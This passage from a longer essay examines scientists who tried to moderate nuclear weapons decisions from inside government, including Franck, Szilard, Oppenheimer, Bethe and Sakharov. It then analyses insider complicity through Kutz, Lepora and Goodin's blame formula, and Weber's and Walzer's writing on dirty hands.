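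In June 1945 seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before considering its use on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly from the national interest. It said that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that international control required, and that an arms race would begin by the next morning. The seven expected other countries to catch up with the United States in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the report.

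Their forecast was good. They wrote it for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the report left out the lives the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report or the note.

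Compton also sat on the official scientific panel, with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. The panel advised Stimson's Interim Committee, which had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that scientists disagreed about demonstrating the bomb. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its members added that they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the committee agreed with the panel on 21 June.

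That disclaimer is odd in a document recommending a military attack, and it helps explain why the scientists' expertise gave them less influence than one might expect. They could not use physics to determine whether a demonstration would persuade Japan's government to surrender. The panel's prestige made its agreement useful to the committee, but if the four had objected, the committee could have replied that the question was outside their field. They did ask the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, but in July Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

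Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and a member of Franck's committee, tried to reach President Truman directly. In a letter to colleagues, published as *Szilard Petition, cover letter* (1945), he wrote that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and that scientists who kept silent would have far less excuse. Mitchell reports in *The First Nuclear Protest* that Szilard's draft of 3 July asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and that Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser the next day for help in countering Szilard.

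The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had 70 signatures and asked for less. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The petition went through army channels, and there is no sign that he saw it before Hiroshima. On 26 July the Allies published terms that did not mention the bomb, and Japan did not accept them. The softened petition had come close to asking for what the Allies did anyway, though the signers could have objected that the terms did not address the emperor's future.

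Officials later listed the signers of Szilard's petition as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the officials used the lists for retaliation.

### The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb

By 1949 Oppenheimer was much better placed to object, because he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons. After the Soviet test, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and has no natural limit to its power.

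All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years, so their objection did not depend on the bomb being impossible. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed a joint pledge with other nations. They thought the United States could catch violations without inspectors because it could detect any test. But the report also recommended making more fissionable material and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. The committee was trying to change what the arsenal contained, and it argued in part that a large stock of atomic bombs made the hydrogen bomb unnecessary.

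*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that few of these scientists held a steady position. The committee had supported slow research on the hydrogen bomb since 1947. Nine days before its report, Oppenheimer thought it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. James Conant, the president of Harvard, opposed it on moral grounds from the start, and Oppenheimer later emphasised Conant's influence when explaining why he had changed his mind. Conant persuaded his committee, whereas Moltke usually had to appeal to people above the committees he sat on.

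The commissioners then voted three to two against the bomb, but the decision was Truman's, and he also heard from other experts. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed for the weapon since the war, lobbied for it with Lawrence. The military chiefs called a Soviet monopoly on it "intolerable". Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, listened to Oppenheimer and then asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

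The committee's technical arguments did not settle the matter either. One member, Lee DuBridge, calculated that a hydrogen bomb would use as much nuclear material as eight atomic bombs and do as much damage as about thirty. Allowing for other costs, he found it two or three times cheaper for a given area of destruction. He therefore had to base his case against the bomb on the claim that it was good only for annihilating large cities, which was a moral and strategic judgement. Truman approved the programme in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950.

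Truman had also forbidden officials and advisers to discuss the hydrogen bomb in public, so the people who knew most about it could not join the debate once the press had the story. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, implied that an open discussion might have changed the decision. A poll taken around the time of the announcement makes this doubtful, because 73 percent supported building the bomb and 18 percent opposed it. But about half also preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviets first, as Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

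Some members of the committee asked that afternoon whether they should resign, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, urged them to stay. They could still withhold their encouragement, which had some effect. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained that he was struggling to recruit theorists while Oppenheimer remained neutral. He thought Julian Schwinger, a physicist at Harvard, might come if Conant said it was appropriate. In the autumn of 1950 the committee also advised that hydrogen bomb tests should not delay work on atomic bombs.

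Lewis Strauss, a former commissioner who supported the hydrogen bomb, complained that people who had opposed it on moral grounds were now giving technical reasons, and said that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the programme. The technical doubts were sound, since new calculations showed that Teller's design would probably fail. But once Oppenheimer was known to dislike the weapon, his opponents could discount even his physics. A scientist who objects risks losing credibility on the one subject where he has authority, whereas the risk for an ordinary official is that the minister will stop listening.

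Oppenheimer's opposition may not have delayed the hydrogen bomb. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, said he saw no delay, because in January 1950 there was no clear technical programme to follow. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Oppenheimer supported it, and later called it "technically sweet". The record does not show whether his moral objection had depended on technical doubts more than the 1949 report suggested, or whether he thought there was no longer any point in resisting, with the decision made and a war on in Korea. In 1954 the government took away his security clearance, partly because of the advice it had asked him for in 1949.

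### Bethe joins the work

Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In February 1950 he told Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, that developing the hydrogen bomb was morally wrong and bad for national security, and that he would take no part in it, though he might reconsider if war broke out. That spring he argued against the weapon in *Scientific American*. After the Korean War began in June, he agreed to consult on the project.

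Bethe hoped to prove that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1989), an essay he wrote in 1954, he explains that a convincing proof would have applied to the Soviets too and made both sides safer. Few insiders have had a reason like this for joining work they opposed. A ministry lawyer, for example, cannot discover that a policy is physically impossible. For several months it looked as though Bethe might succeed. A new design ended that hope in the spring of 1951, but he stayed and later led the theoretical work.

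He later wrote, in his 1954 essay, that a country in a race must try to win it. Garwin and von Hippel (2005), in *In Memoriam*, quote another explanation he gave, which combines the premises of replacement and room: somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and by being around Los Alamos "I might still be a force for disarmament".

The first half of that explanation is weaker than it sounds. Los Alamos was short of theorists, and Galison and Bernstein quote the physicist John Wheeler calling the shortage "terrifying" as he tried to recruit Richard Feynman, who declined. Teller left the laboratory in the autumn of 1951. Early the next year, while Bethe was there, serious problems arose with the design of the first full test, and he credited the whole group with solving them. Somebody else would probably have done Bethe's work eventually, but few people could have done it as well,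 so by staying he probably advanced the weapon more than most physicists would have.

Bethe's reputation as a sceptic also helped the hydrogen bomb programme. In *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalls presenting the new design to Oppenheimer's committee in June 1951 because Teller expected doubters such as Oppenheimer and Rabi to take it better from Bethe. He also says Oppenheimer respected his scientific judgement but had no particular interest in his political judgement. The committee had called him in 1949 mainly to ask whether the bomb would work, and he volunteered his view that the country should not build it.

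Bethe became an influential advocate of arms control. He joined Dwight Eisenhower's science advisory committee in 1957 and chaired a government panel on whether other countries could secretly break a ban on nuclear tests. The panel's work led to talks with Soviet experts in Geneva. Teller and his colleagues then argued that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Bethe was sceptical, but he did his own analysis and concluded that they were right in principle, although this hurt his cause. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests, and Garwin and Gottfried (2005) judge in *Hans in War and Peace* that it did little to slow the arms race.

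Bethe had more success against missile defence. In 1968 he and Richard Garwin published an article explaining how an attacker could defeat the planned American system with decoys, and physicists used it to brief Congress and their local communities. Support for the system weakened, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. Garwin, who co-wrote both tributes, has a stake in this account, but the sequence of events is public. Bethe had secret knowledge and the trust of officials, and he achieved most when he also argued publicly. Nobody can say whether he needed to work on the hydrogen bomb to be heard, because he already had great authority from the war.

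He was never comfortable with what he had done. In 1954 he still called the bomb a calamity, and he said about his decision that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist". In 1995, at 88, he called on scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons, saying that individuals could influence the process "by withholding their skills". If he was right, theorists could also have influenced it in 1950 by refusing to join Los Alamos, which was struggling to recruit them.

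### Sakharov and the Soviet tests

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had even more technical standing. In the late 1950s he estimated that fallout from each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually claim about ten thousand victims. In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists that the country would resume testing after a pause of almost three years. Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would help the Americans more than the Soviet Union and would endanger the talks on a test ban. Sakharov recalls in his memoirs that Khrushchev answered at the meal afterwards, telling everyone present that Sakharov was meddling in politics and should leave it to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work on a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested, which exploded that October.

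Sakharov's request the following year was much narrower. Two Soviet laboratories were about to test powerful bombs of similar design, and he wanted one of the tests cancelled because he thought it served no military purpose. He was as well qualified to judge this as anyone in the country. He appealed to Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge, and then telephoned Khrushchev, but the test went ahead. Sakharov wrote that he put his head down on the table and wept.

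That same year he urged Slavsky to revive an older proposal for a treaty banning all tests except those underground, which would avoid the dispute over inspections. Slavsky promised to pass it on, and in August 1963 the Soviet Union signed such a treaty with the United States and Britain. Sakharov was proud of his part in the treaty. But Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, the Americans and British had offered a draft treaty in August 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis that October gave both sides a new reason to agree. Sakharov may have helped by raising the idea inside the ministry at the right time, though there is no evidence that this changed Khrushchev's mind.

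Sakharov's memoirs also bear on the American decision of 1949. Garwin and Gottfried cite them as evidence that the Soviet authorities would never have considered an agreement to forgo the hydrogen bomb. Sakharov was then a young physicist with no say in diplomacy, but he knew the programme from inside. If they are right, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have failed. Bethe thought that even a Soviet refusal might have helped the United States by winning over doubtful scientists and foreign opinion.

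It is also unclear how much the American programme helped the Soviet one. In the 1982 interview, Bethe favoured a theory that Soviet scientists had learned the design from the fallout of the American test in 1952. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) likewise argues that if any hydrogen bomb secrets reached the Soviets, they came from early testing and not from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the test, but the attempt failed because a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

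### Heisenberg's account of himself

Much of what we know about Sakharov and Bethe comes from their own recollections, and Werner Heisenberg's postwar account shows how misleading such evidence can be. Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime uranium project, said that he and his colleagues had kept control of the work and that circumstances had spared them from having to decide whether to build a bomb. In a 1956 book, the journalist Robert Jungk turned this into a story of scientists who had deliberately kept the weapon from Hitler.

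When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg and nine other German scientists were interned at Farm Hall, a country house where the British were secretly recording them. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of the foreign ministry official who had initialled the reply on deportations, suggested that the physicists had failed because they had not really wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had helped to discover nuclear fission, said he did not believe this. In one explanation that evening, Heisenberg greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. The error fits the view that he had never worked the problem through, rather than the view that he knew how to build a bomb and hid this from his government.

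Heisenberg and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr remembered their 1941 meeting in occupied Copenhagen very differently. In letters he drafted but never sent, Bohr wrote that Heisenberg had given him the impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. He wrote these drafts long after the meeting, so they are imperfect evidence too.

In 1942 Heisenberg told German officials that a bomb would take years, and they gave the project modest resources. He may have been trying to discourage them or giving his honest estimate, and the officials would have acted the same way in either case. When experts influence a government through technical advice, their motives are therefore very hard to establish afterwards. Lösener's recollections raised the same difficulty. The Franck Report and the committee's 1949 report are stronger evidence because their authors put their views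 on record before they knew the outcome, though neither shows how much it influenced anyone.

### What Rotblat achieved outside

After leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat took up medical physics and began campaigning. He helped found an association of British atomic scientists and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy. His work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War for private talks. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

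Rotblat's departure removed only one physicist from the project, and the Chicago scientists who stayed failed to stop the attack on Hiroshima in 1945. Staying did let them put a warning on record, whereas Rotblat had been ordered to keep his reasons for leaving to himself. But by leaving, he avoided doing any further work on the bomb.

The later comparison is harder because insiders and outsiders were working on the same treaties. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed automatic instruments to check for underground tests. Their governments discussed the idea but could not agree on a full ban. Pugwash scientists also spent years trying to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, so the 1972 treaty is counted among their achievements as well as Bethe's, and there is no way to divide the credit. The conferences were useful partly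 because some participants could report back to their governments, which Rotblat could not have done alone.

Sakharov eventually tried both courses. In 1968 he wrote an essay, which circulated abroad, calling for superpower cooperation and intellectual freedom. The authorities barred him from secret work, but he now had readers all over the world, many of whom paid attention because he had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

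## Complicity: how much blame falls on those who take part in order to mitigate

Hans Bethe called the hydrogen bomb morally wrong in February 1950, and within months he had agreed to work on it. If he was right about the bomb, he was complicit in it, because he knowingly contributed to a wrong that other people committed. Most insiders who stay to moderate a policy are in the same position, since they have to help carry it out to keep their posts. The permission premise is that they may do so. Whether it is true depends partly on how much blame complicity brings, and on whether someone can be to blame for contributing to a wrong and still be right to do it.

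### Kutz and the bombers of Dresden

In February 1945 hundreds of Allied bombers set fire to Dresden, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had been missing. The philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds every participant accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in the raid. His general principle, quoted in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, is that people are accountable for what they do together "independently of the actual difference I make". On this view there is something morally wrong with an airman who doesn't care about 35,000 dead civilians because he had no effect on the number.

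Hanne Vik, the invented official who signs detention orders, intentionally does her part in the detention scheme. Kutz would therefore hold her accountable for it, even if her deputy would have signed more orders. He thinks everyone who takes part is accountable in some form, but the appropriate response depends on the person's position and on who is responding, since a victim may react differently from an onlooker. As Luban notes, Kutz also allows for participants who would prefer parts of the shared project to fail. That describes the moderating insider, though Kutz's book doesn't discuss people who join a wrongful project to make it less bad.

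In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) later applied his view to the US Justice Department lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that the laws against torture did not apply to the interrogation of terrorism suspects. He accepts that the abuse might have happened without the lawyers, but still considers them accomplices because their advice could have made a difference. Their government had asked what they thought of its conduct, and they answered "good idea, boss" instead of at least saying "wait a minute".

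Lawyers in the armed forces and the State Department did say "wait a minute". They worked for the same government, so they took part in the joint project if it was the whole campaign against terrorism, but opposed it if it was the interrogation programme. Moltke's case raises the same problem, because he took part in Germany's war but not, in any ordinary sense, in the shootings he argued against. Kutz's principle gives a clear answer only after we have decided how broadly to define the project, and an insider will be tempted to define it narrowly.

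### Contributing without joining in

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) begins with a question that a young soldier once asked Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières. He wanted to know whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit, though she had certainly not joined him in anything. Lepora wrote the book with the philosopher Robert Goodin.

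Lepora and Goodin think Kutz fails to distinguish participating in a project from contributing to it. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin regard people as complicit if they voluntarily contribute to a wrong and know, or should know, both that they are contributing and that it is wrong. Such people have "a case to answer", even if they have a good answer.

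Lepora and Goodin say in a 2017 summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise*, that the contribution that complicity requires may be only potentially causal. Kutz likewise requires an act of a kind that could have helped, so the two accounts are closer on causation than they first appear. Lepora and Goodin's account still fits the moderating insider better, because it covers people who contribute without making the project their own and treats complicity as a matter of degree.

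Accounts of complicity that rely on causation have trouble when many people together contribute more than an outcome requires. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) imagines a villain who hires an assassin with hundreds of small donations, having raised far more than he needs. No single donation was necessary, yet every donor seems to share the guilt. Katz (2023) discusses people who buy from companies that do wrong in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, and replies that someone can causally contribute to an outcome without making a difference to it. Katz also doubts that buying something counts as joining in a group action, which Kutz's approach would require. If Katz is right about causation, Vik contributes to each detention she orders even when her deputy would have ordered it in her place.

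### The formula and its four factors

Lepora and Goodin express the amount of blame as a function of four factors. In an online guide to the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, the formula reads

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A person's responsibility for contributing to a wrong depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew their act would contribute to it, and knew it was wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, they bear no responsibility. People count as knowing what they could and should have found out, so officials can't reduce their blame by deliberately not asking where detainees are taken.

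Badness refers to how serious the wrong is, regardless of how wicked the wrongdoer is. Lepora and Goodin give the example of a man who threatens to kill another man's wife unless the husband kills a different woman. The husband does the worse thing but acts under duress, so the man who threatened him is more to blame. For the same reason, a minister's sincere belief in a terrible policy does not make an official who helps with it any less complicit.

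A person's contribution depends on how essential their help was, how close it came to the harm in the chain of causes, whether anyone could still reverse it, and how large a part they had in the planning. A contribution is essential if the wrong would not happen without it in any similar situation. An official whose deputy would do the same work is therefore less than essential, so the replacement argument reduces blame to a limited extent. But Vik signs the detention orders herself, which puts her very close to the harm and raises her contribution again.

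Shared purpose is how far, and how strongly, a person wants what the wrongdoer wants, but someone can be to blame without sharing that purpose at all.

Suppose badness runs from 0 to 10, and responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1. An official who is fully responsible makes a contribution of 0.2 to a wrong of badness 10 and does not share its purpose. Her blame is

(1 × 10 × 0.2) + (1 × 0) = 2.

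A colleague at the next desk does identical work but believes in the policy, with a shared purpose of 3. His blame is

(1 × 10 × 0.2) + (1 × 3) = 5.

If soldiers force a third person to do the same work at gunpoint, that person's responsibility and blame are both 0. Milder pressure reduces blame less. If the threat of dismissal reduced the first official's responsibility to 0.8, her blame would fall only from 2 to 1.6.

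Lepora and Goodin leave the harm Vik prevents out of these sums and weigh it separately, because they want us to remember what is on both sides of the balance as well as the overall result. If her blame is 2, it is 2 whether her staying spares 150 people a year or spares nobody because her deputy would be just as merciful. But she has something to set against that blame only in the first case. Being complicit, they write, "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". The political philosopher Henry Shue, in *Complicity and torture* (2017), found this persuasive for people who contribute to a wrong without sharing its purpose.

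So complicity alone does not make the permission premise false. Lepora and Goodin apply their view to doctors whose treatment of prisoners between bouts of torture may allow the torturers to continue. Their 2017 response to critics, *On complicity and compromise: a reply*, restates their view that such a doctor should respect the patient's wish for treatment, even if this makes the doctor complicit. An official can seldom rely on consent in this way. The 700 people whom Vik sends to the camps have not asked her to stay, and they gain nothing from the exemptions she gives to others.

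### Scoring Lösener and Moltke

Luban judged the two German lawyers, Lösener and Moltke, by these four factors without assigning numerical scores. The badness of the wrongdoing counted against both men, since Lösener's ministry persecuted the Jews and Moltke's army committed war crimes.

Luban also holds both men fully responsible, because they knew what was happening and stayed voluntarily. Lösener wrote that a civil servant could not leave the Nazi Party without bringing catastrophe on his family, but Luban replies that nothing obliged him to keep the Jewish desk. He could have resigned from the ministry without being persecuted, though he would have been out of work. Luban's verdict is less convincing for Moltke, who was a conscript and so had less choice about being in his post, though he did choose how to use it.

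The two men's contributions differ greatly. Luban finds that Moltke made no direct contribution to war crimes, whereas Lösener's drafting comes close to making him a principal wrongdoer. If he was one, the formula would understate his blame, because Lepora and Goodin designed it for people who contribute to someone else's wrong.

Lösener could answer that his distinctive contribution was the clauses that exempted people, since without him the laws would still have existed and would have covered more people. Luban accepts this, but he replies that Lösener probably had a hand in the persecuting clauses too, and that someone who writes a clause helps to cause its effects even if another drafter would have written a worse one. Lösener therefore made both harmful and helpful contributions, and Luban says that "they don't cancel each other out". The exemptions don't reduce his blame for the persecuting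 clauses, because they did nothing for the people whom the decree still covered.

Moltke shared none of the regime's purposes. Lösener opposed the murders, but he shared part of the aim of the laws he was softening. He had joined the Nazi Party out of conviction, and by his own account he wanted Jews to have a secure second-class status, not equality.

The nature of the job may also matter. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, a critique of Kutz, mainly argues that a person can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the institution it belongs to. Lösener's post fits this description, since the ministry needed a specialist on Jews only because it was persecuting them. Moltke, by contrast, gave advice on international law that an army without criminal aims would also need.

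Lepora and Goodin leave character out of their formula, but Luban found he could not ignore it. He credits both men with courage and thinks Moltke had a much broader moral imagination. Considering character helps in judging a life, but it is risky in deciding how much blame an act deserves, because a brave man and a timid one can draft the same decree.

### Complicity by consorting

An official can contribute to a wrong just by being there. Lepora and Goodin call keeping company with wrongdoers "consorting", and they count it as complicity only if it has some causal effect, such as making the wrongdoers think their companions approve.

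Adolf Eichmann described such an effect. In January 1942 he attended the conference at Wannsee, where senior officials discussed the plan to murder Europe's Jews. In Arendt's account, which Luban quotes, seeing "no one, no one at all" who was against the plan did the most to soothe his conscience. An official who was privately appalled but stayed silent to save his influence for later would have helped to reassure him.

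Luban's worry about the effect on colleagues has a similar basis. People who are unsure whether something is alarming check whether others are alarmed, while the others are doing the same. In the formula, this effect is part of contribution, which is multiplied by badness. If an official's presence raised her contribution from 0.2 to 0.25, her blame would rise from 2 to 2.5.

Taking part can make crimes look normal, but objecting aloud can remove much of this effect. Luban thinks Moltke did not have this effect on his colleagues, because he argued against the crimes openly, whereas the more guarded Lösener gave his colleagues less chance to notice his doubts. But even Moltke could not object in public, and the diarist Friedrich Reck took him for a supporter.

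Staying silent may make someone complicit even when the silence has no effect. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that a bystander who stays silent during sexual harassment can be complicit without causally contributing to it or intending to take part. If so, both Kutz's account and Lepora and Goodin's are incomplete. Lepora and Goodin could reply that silence is at least a potential contribution whenever someone might have listened to an objection. That reply works for a small committee, but it is weaker for a junior official in a meeting where nobody would have listened.

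### Can anyone add these things up?

The numbers above are invented, and the choice of units can change who is more blameworthy. Suppose a believer with a shared purpose of 3 contributes 0.1, half as much as the official who opposes the policy. His blame is 1 + 3 = 4, twice hers. If we measure badness out of 100 instead of 10, her blame becomes 20 and his becomes 10 + 3 = 13, so she is now more blameworthy, though nothing about either of them has changed. We could restore the order by rescaling shared purpose too, but we would need to know how much wanting a wrong counts relative to helping it along, and there is no obvious way to work that out.

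The multiplied part of the formula is easier to defend. If two officials are equally responsible and neither shares the purpose of a wrong, the one who contributes twice as much to it gets twice the blame, whatever scale is used. But this assumes contributions come in amounts, and Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, rejects the idea that one thing can be more of a cause than another. Lepora and Goodin have a partial answer, since closeness to the harm and a role in planning can vary by degrees even if causation does not.

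The addition also gives odd results at the extremes. Someone who longs for a wrong but contributes nothing to it still scores 3, so we have to check that a person is complicit at all before using the formula. A bank teller forced at gunpoint to open the vault scores zero even if he is delighted by the robbery.

The book's reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013) called the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people think through their predicament. That seems right if we treat the framework as four questions, as Luban did. But it can't determine whether an official should stay, because her blame score of 2 and the 150 people she spares can't be measured in the same unit.

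A harder objection is that the insider's good intentions don't reduce her blame for what she contributes. Wanting to mitigate only keeps her shared purpose at zero, so she gets the same score as a careerist who is indifferent to the policy and does the same work for the salary. Lepora and Goodin themselves describe a doctor who, for a large sum, prescribes drugs that a woman will use to keep her husband asleep while she sees her lover. The doctor would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, so he doesn't share her purpose at all.

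Many people will feel that the insider deserves less blame than the careerist. Lepora and Goodin would count her good intentions in her favor, like the good she does, without reducing her blame. They think this describes her situation better than saying that she does nothing wrong because her intentions are pure. On their view, the harm she did to people still counts against her, but two officials who deserve the same blame may deserve very different overall judgments.

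Kutz reports that under British law an accomplice need only know that an act will tend to help a crime, whereas the dominant American rule requires the accomplice to intend to help it. An insider who knows that her drafting helps a criminal policy, but wishes the policy would fail, could be an accomplice under the British rule and not count as one under the American rule.

A practical reason not to let good intentions reduce the blame for contributing is that any careerist can claim them, and outsiders can rarely check. We depend largely on Lösener's own word for his motives, but anyone can read the laws he helped to write.

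## Doing wrong for a good end: Weber, Walzer and Margalit

An official can be partly to blame for a wrong and still be right to take part in it, if taking part does enough good. Political thinkers have argued since Machiavelli about whether a good end can justify wrongdoing, and those who believe so disagree about the limits.

Tomas Lind, a hypothetical lawyer, works in an interior ministry. His government wants to take children away from a travelling minority and raise them in state institutions, with no contact with their parents. The ruling party's draft rule applies to every child under sixteen, about 6,000 children. The minister is nervous about the reaction and has asked Lind to draft something milder. Lind believes he could reduce the number to 2,000, but he thinks both versions are cruel.

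### Weber's leader and Weber's civil servant

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted two ways of acting on principle. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction ("ethic of ultimate ends" in the English translation) does what is right and leaves the results to God. Weber's example is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist, who is unmoved by proof that his action will leave his own class more oppressed. If things go badly, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the results they could have foreseen and allows for people's ordinary failings.

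On the first view Lind should probably refuse. On the second he has to work out what will happen to each draft. Suppose parliament has a one in four chance of passing the party's version, because many members find it extreme, and a 90 percent chance of passing his. The harsh draft would then take 1,500 children on average, and the milder one 1,800. By making the rule respectable enough to pass, Lind would make things slightly worse.

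Weber thought politicians had to follow the ethic of responsibility, because politics relies on violence and they cannot disown its consequences. But he also thought that no ethics could establish when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. He was moved by the mature person who feels responsible for consequences and still at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He concluded that a person with a calling for politics needs both the ethic of responsibility and the ethic of conviction, but he did not say where the point of refusal lies.

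Weber was describing political leaders in this passage, a point often missed by people who quote it when writing about serving bad governments. Earlier in the same lecture, he sets a very different standard for civil servants. An official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but if the superior insists, the official should carry it out "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber believed the whole apparatus of government would collapse without this self-denial. A politician's job was to take a stand and fight for it, and a leader could not pass responsibility for his actions to anyone else. Weber thought that officials of high moral standing made irresponsible politicians, and that Germany had suffered from having them in leading positions.

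By Weber's standard, Lind should tell the minister what he thinks and then draft whichever version the minister wants, with equal care. If he uses his drafting to limit the damage against the minister's wishes, he is fighting as a politician does, but without having to face parliament or the voters. If the rule turns out badly, he can say that the minister decided. A moderating insider in the civil service therefore reasons like Weber's leader while keeping an official's protection from blame. If Lind takes credit for the 4,000 children he spares, he must also answer for the 2,000.

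Cabinet members such as Mark Esper are closer to Weber's leaders. Weber also described "political" officials, such as the French prefects, whom a government could transfer or dismiss at will. *Your City or Your Soul* (Jurecic 2017) applies Weber only to the Trump administration's political appointees, who fit his categories better than career staff do.

Weber's rule for civil servants looks worse after conscientious officials put Hitler's decrees into effect, which he did not live to see. Taken literally, it would have let Schlegelberger object and then sign. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of a book by Dennis Thompson, Dobel (1988) gives a reason to reject so strict a rule. An official's oath has value only because the person swearing it has integrity, so it is doubtful that the oath can require them to set aside the commitments that made it credible. If Dobel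 is right, Lind can't simply leave the question to his minister. But this gives him at least as much reason to refuse to draft the rule as to soften it.

### Walzer's torture order

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern name, dirty hands, which he took from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Someone in politics has dirty hands when they can do right overall only by doing something that remains wrong. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He travels to the colony to negotiate with the rebels, and must first decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader. The prisoner probably knows where his side has hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within twenty-four hours. The politician orders the torture, though he believes that torture is always wrong and often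 said so during his campaign.

Walzer thinks the politician does the right thing and is still guilty of a moral crime. Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for the guilt or debt that stays with someone who does wrong for a sufficient reason.

Many philosophers find this contradictory. Kai Nielsen called it "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues", an objection C. A. J. Coady discusses in *The Problem of Dirty Hands* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nielsen thinks the politician faces two evils and does nothing wrong by choosing the lesser, as he should. He will probably feel guilty, but that doesn't mean he is.

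Walzer had already answered utilitarians who argued along these lines. Some treated moral rules as summaries of what usually works best. He said that if they were right, someone who broke a rule for a good reason could be proud of it. But people who break such rules usually offer an excuse along with their justification. Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", which gives a reason for his cruelty without denying it. Others held that guilt is useful because it stops people from breaking rules too readily. Walzer replied that anyone who believed this, and thought he had done nothing wrong, would stop feeling guilty.

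This is good evidence that people treat a rule as still in force after they have overridden it, though it doesn't prove that they are right to. The contradiction is easier to avoid if we separate what the politician should do from what he owes the prisoner. Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. A person can have that duty and still have chosen correctly. Walzer makes the stronger claim that the politician is guilty, but even the weaker claim matters in Lind's case. If he drafts the milder rule and spares 4,000 children, he may still owe something to the other 2,000. He might, for example, keep a record of where the state sends each child, so that the families can find one another later, and admit his own part as soon as he can.

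Lösener's memoir, with its list of rescues, falls short of this standard. Walzer wrote that a man who was a politician and nothing else would pretend his hands were clean.

Walzer also thinks that feeling terrible is not enough to atone for a wrong. He complains that Weber's tragic hero atones for his crimes only by suffering, and so "he himself fixes the price he pays". Walzer prefers the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill for their cause and accept execution for it, though he admits that there is nobody to punish politicians in this way.

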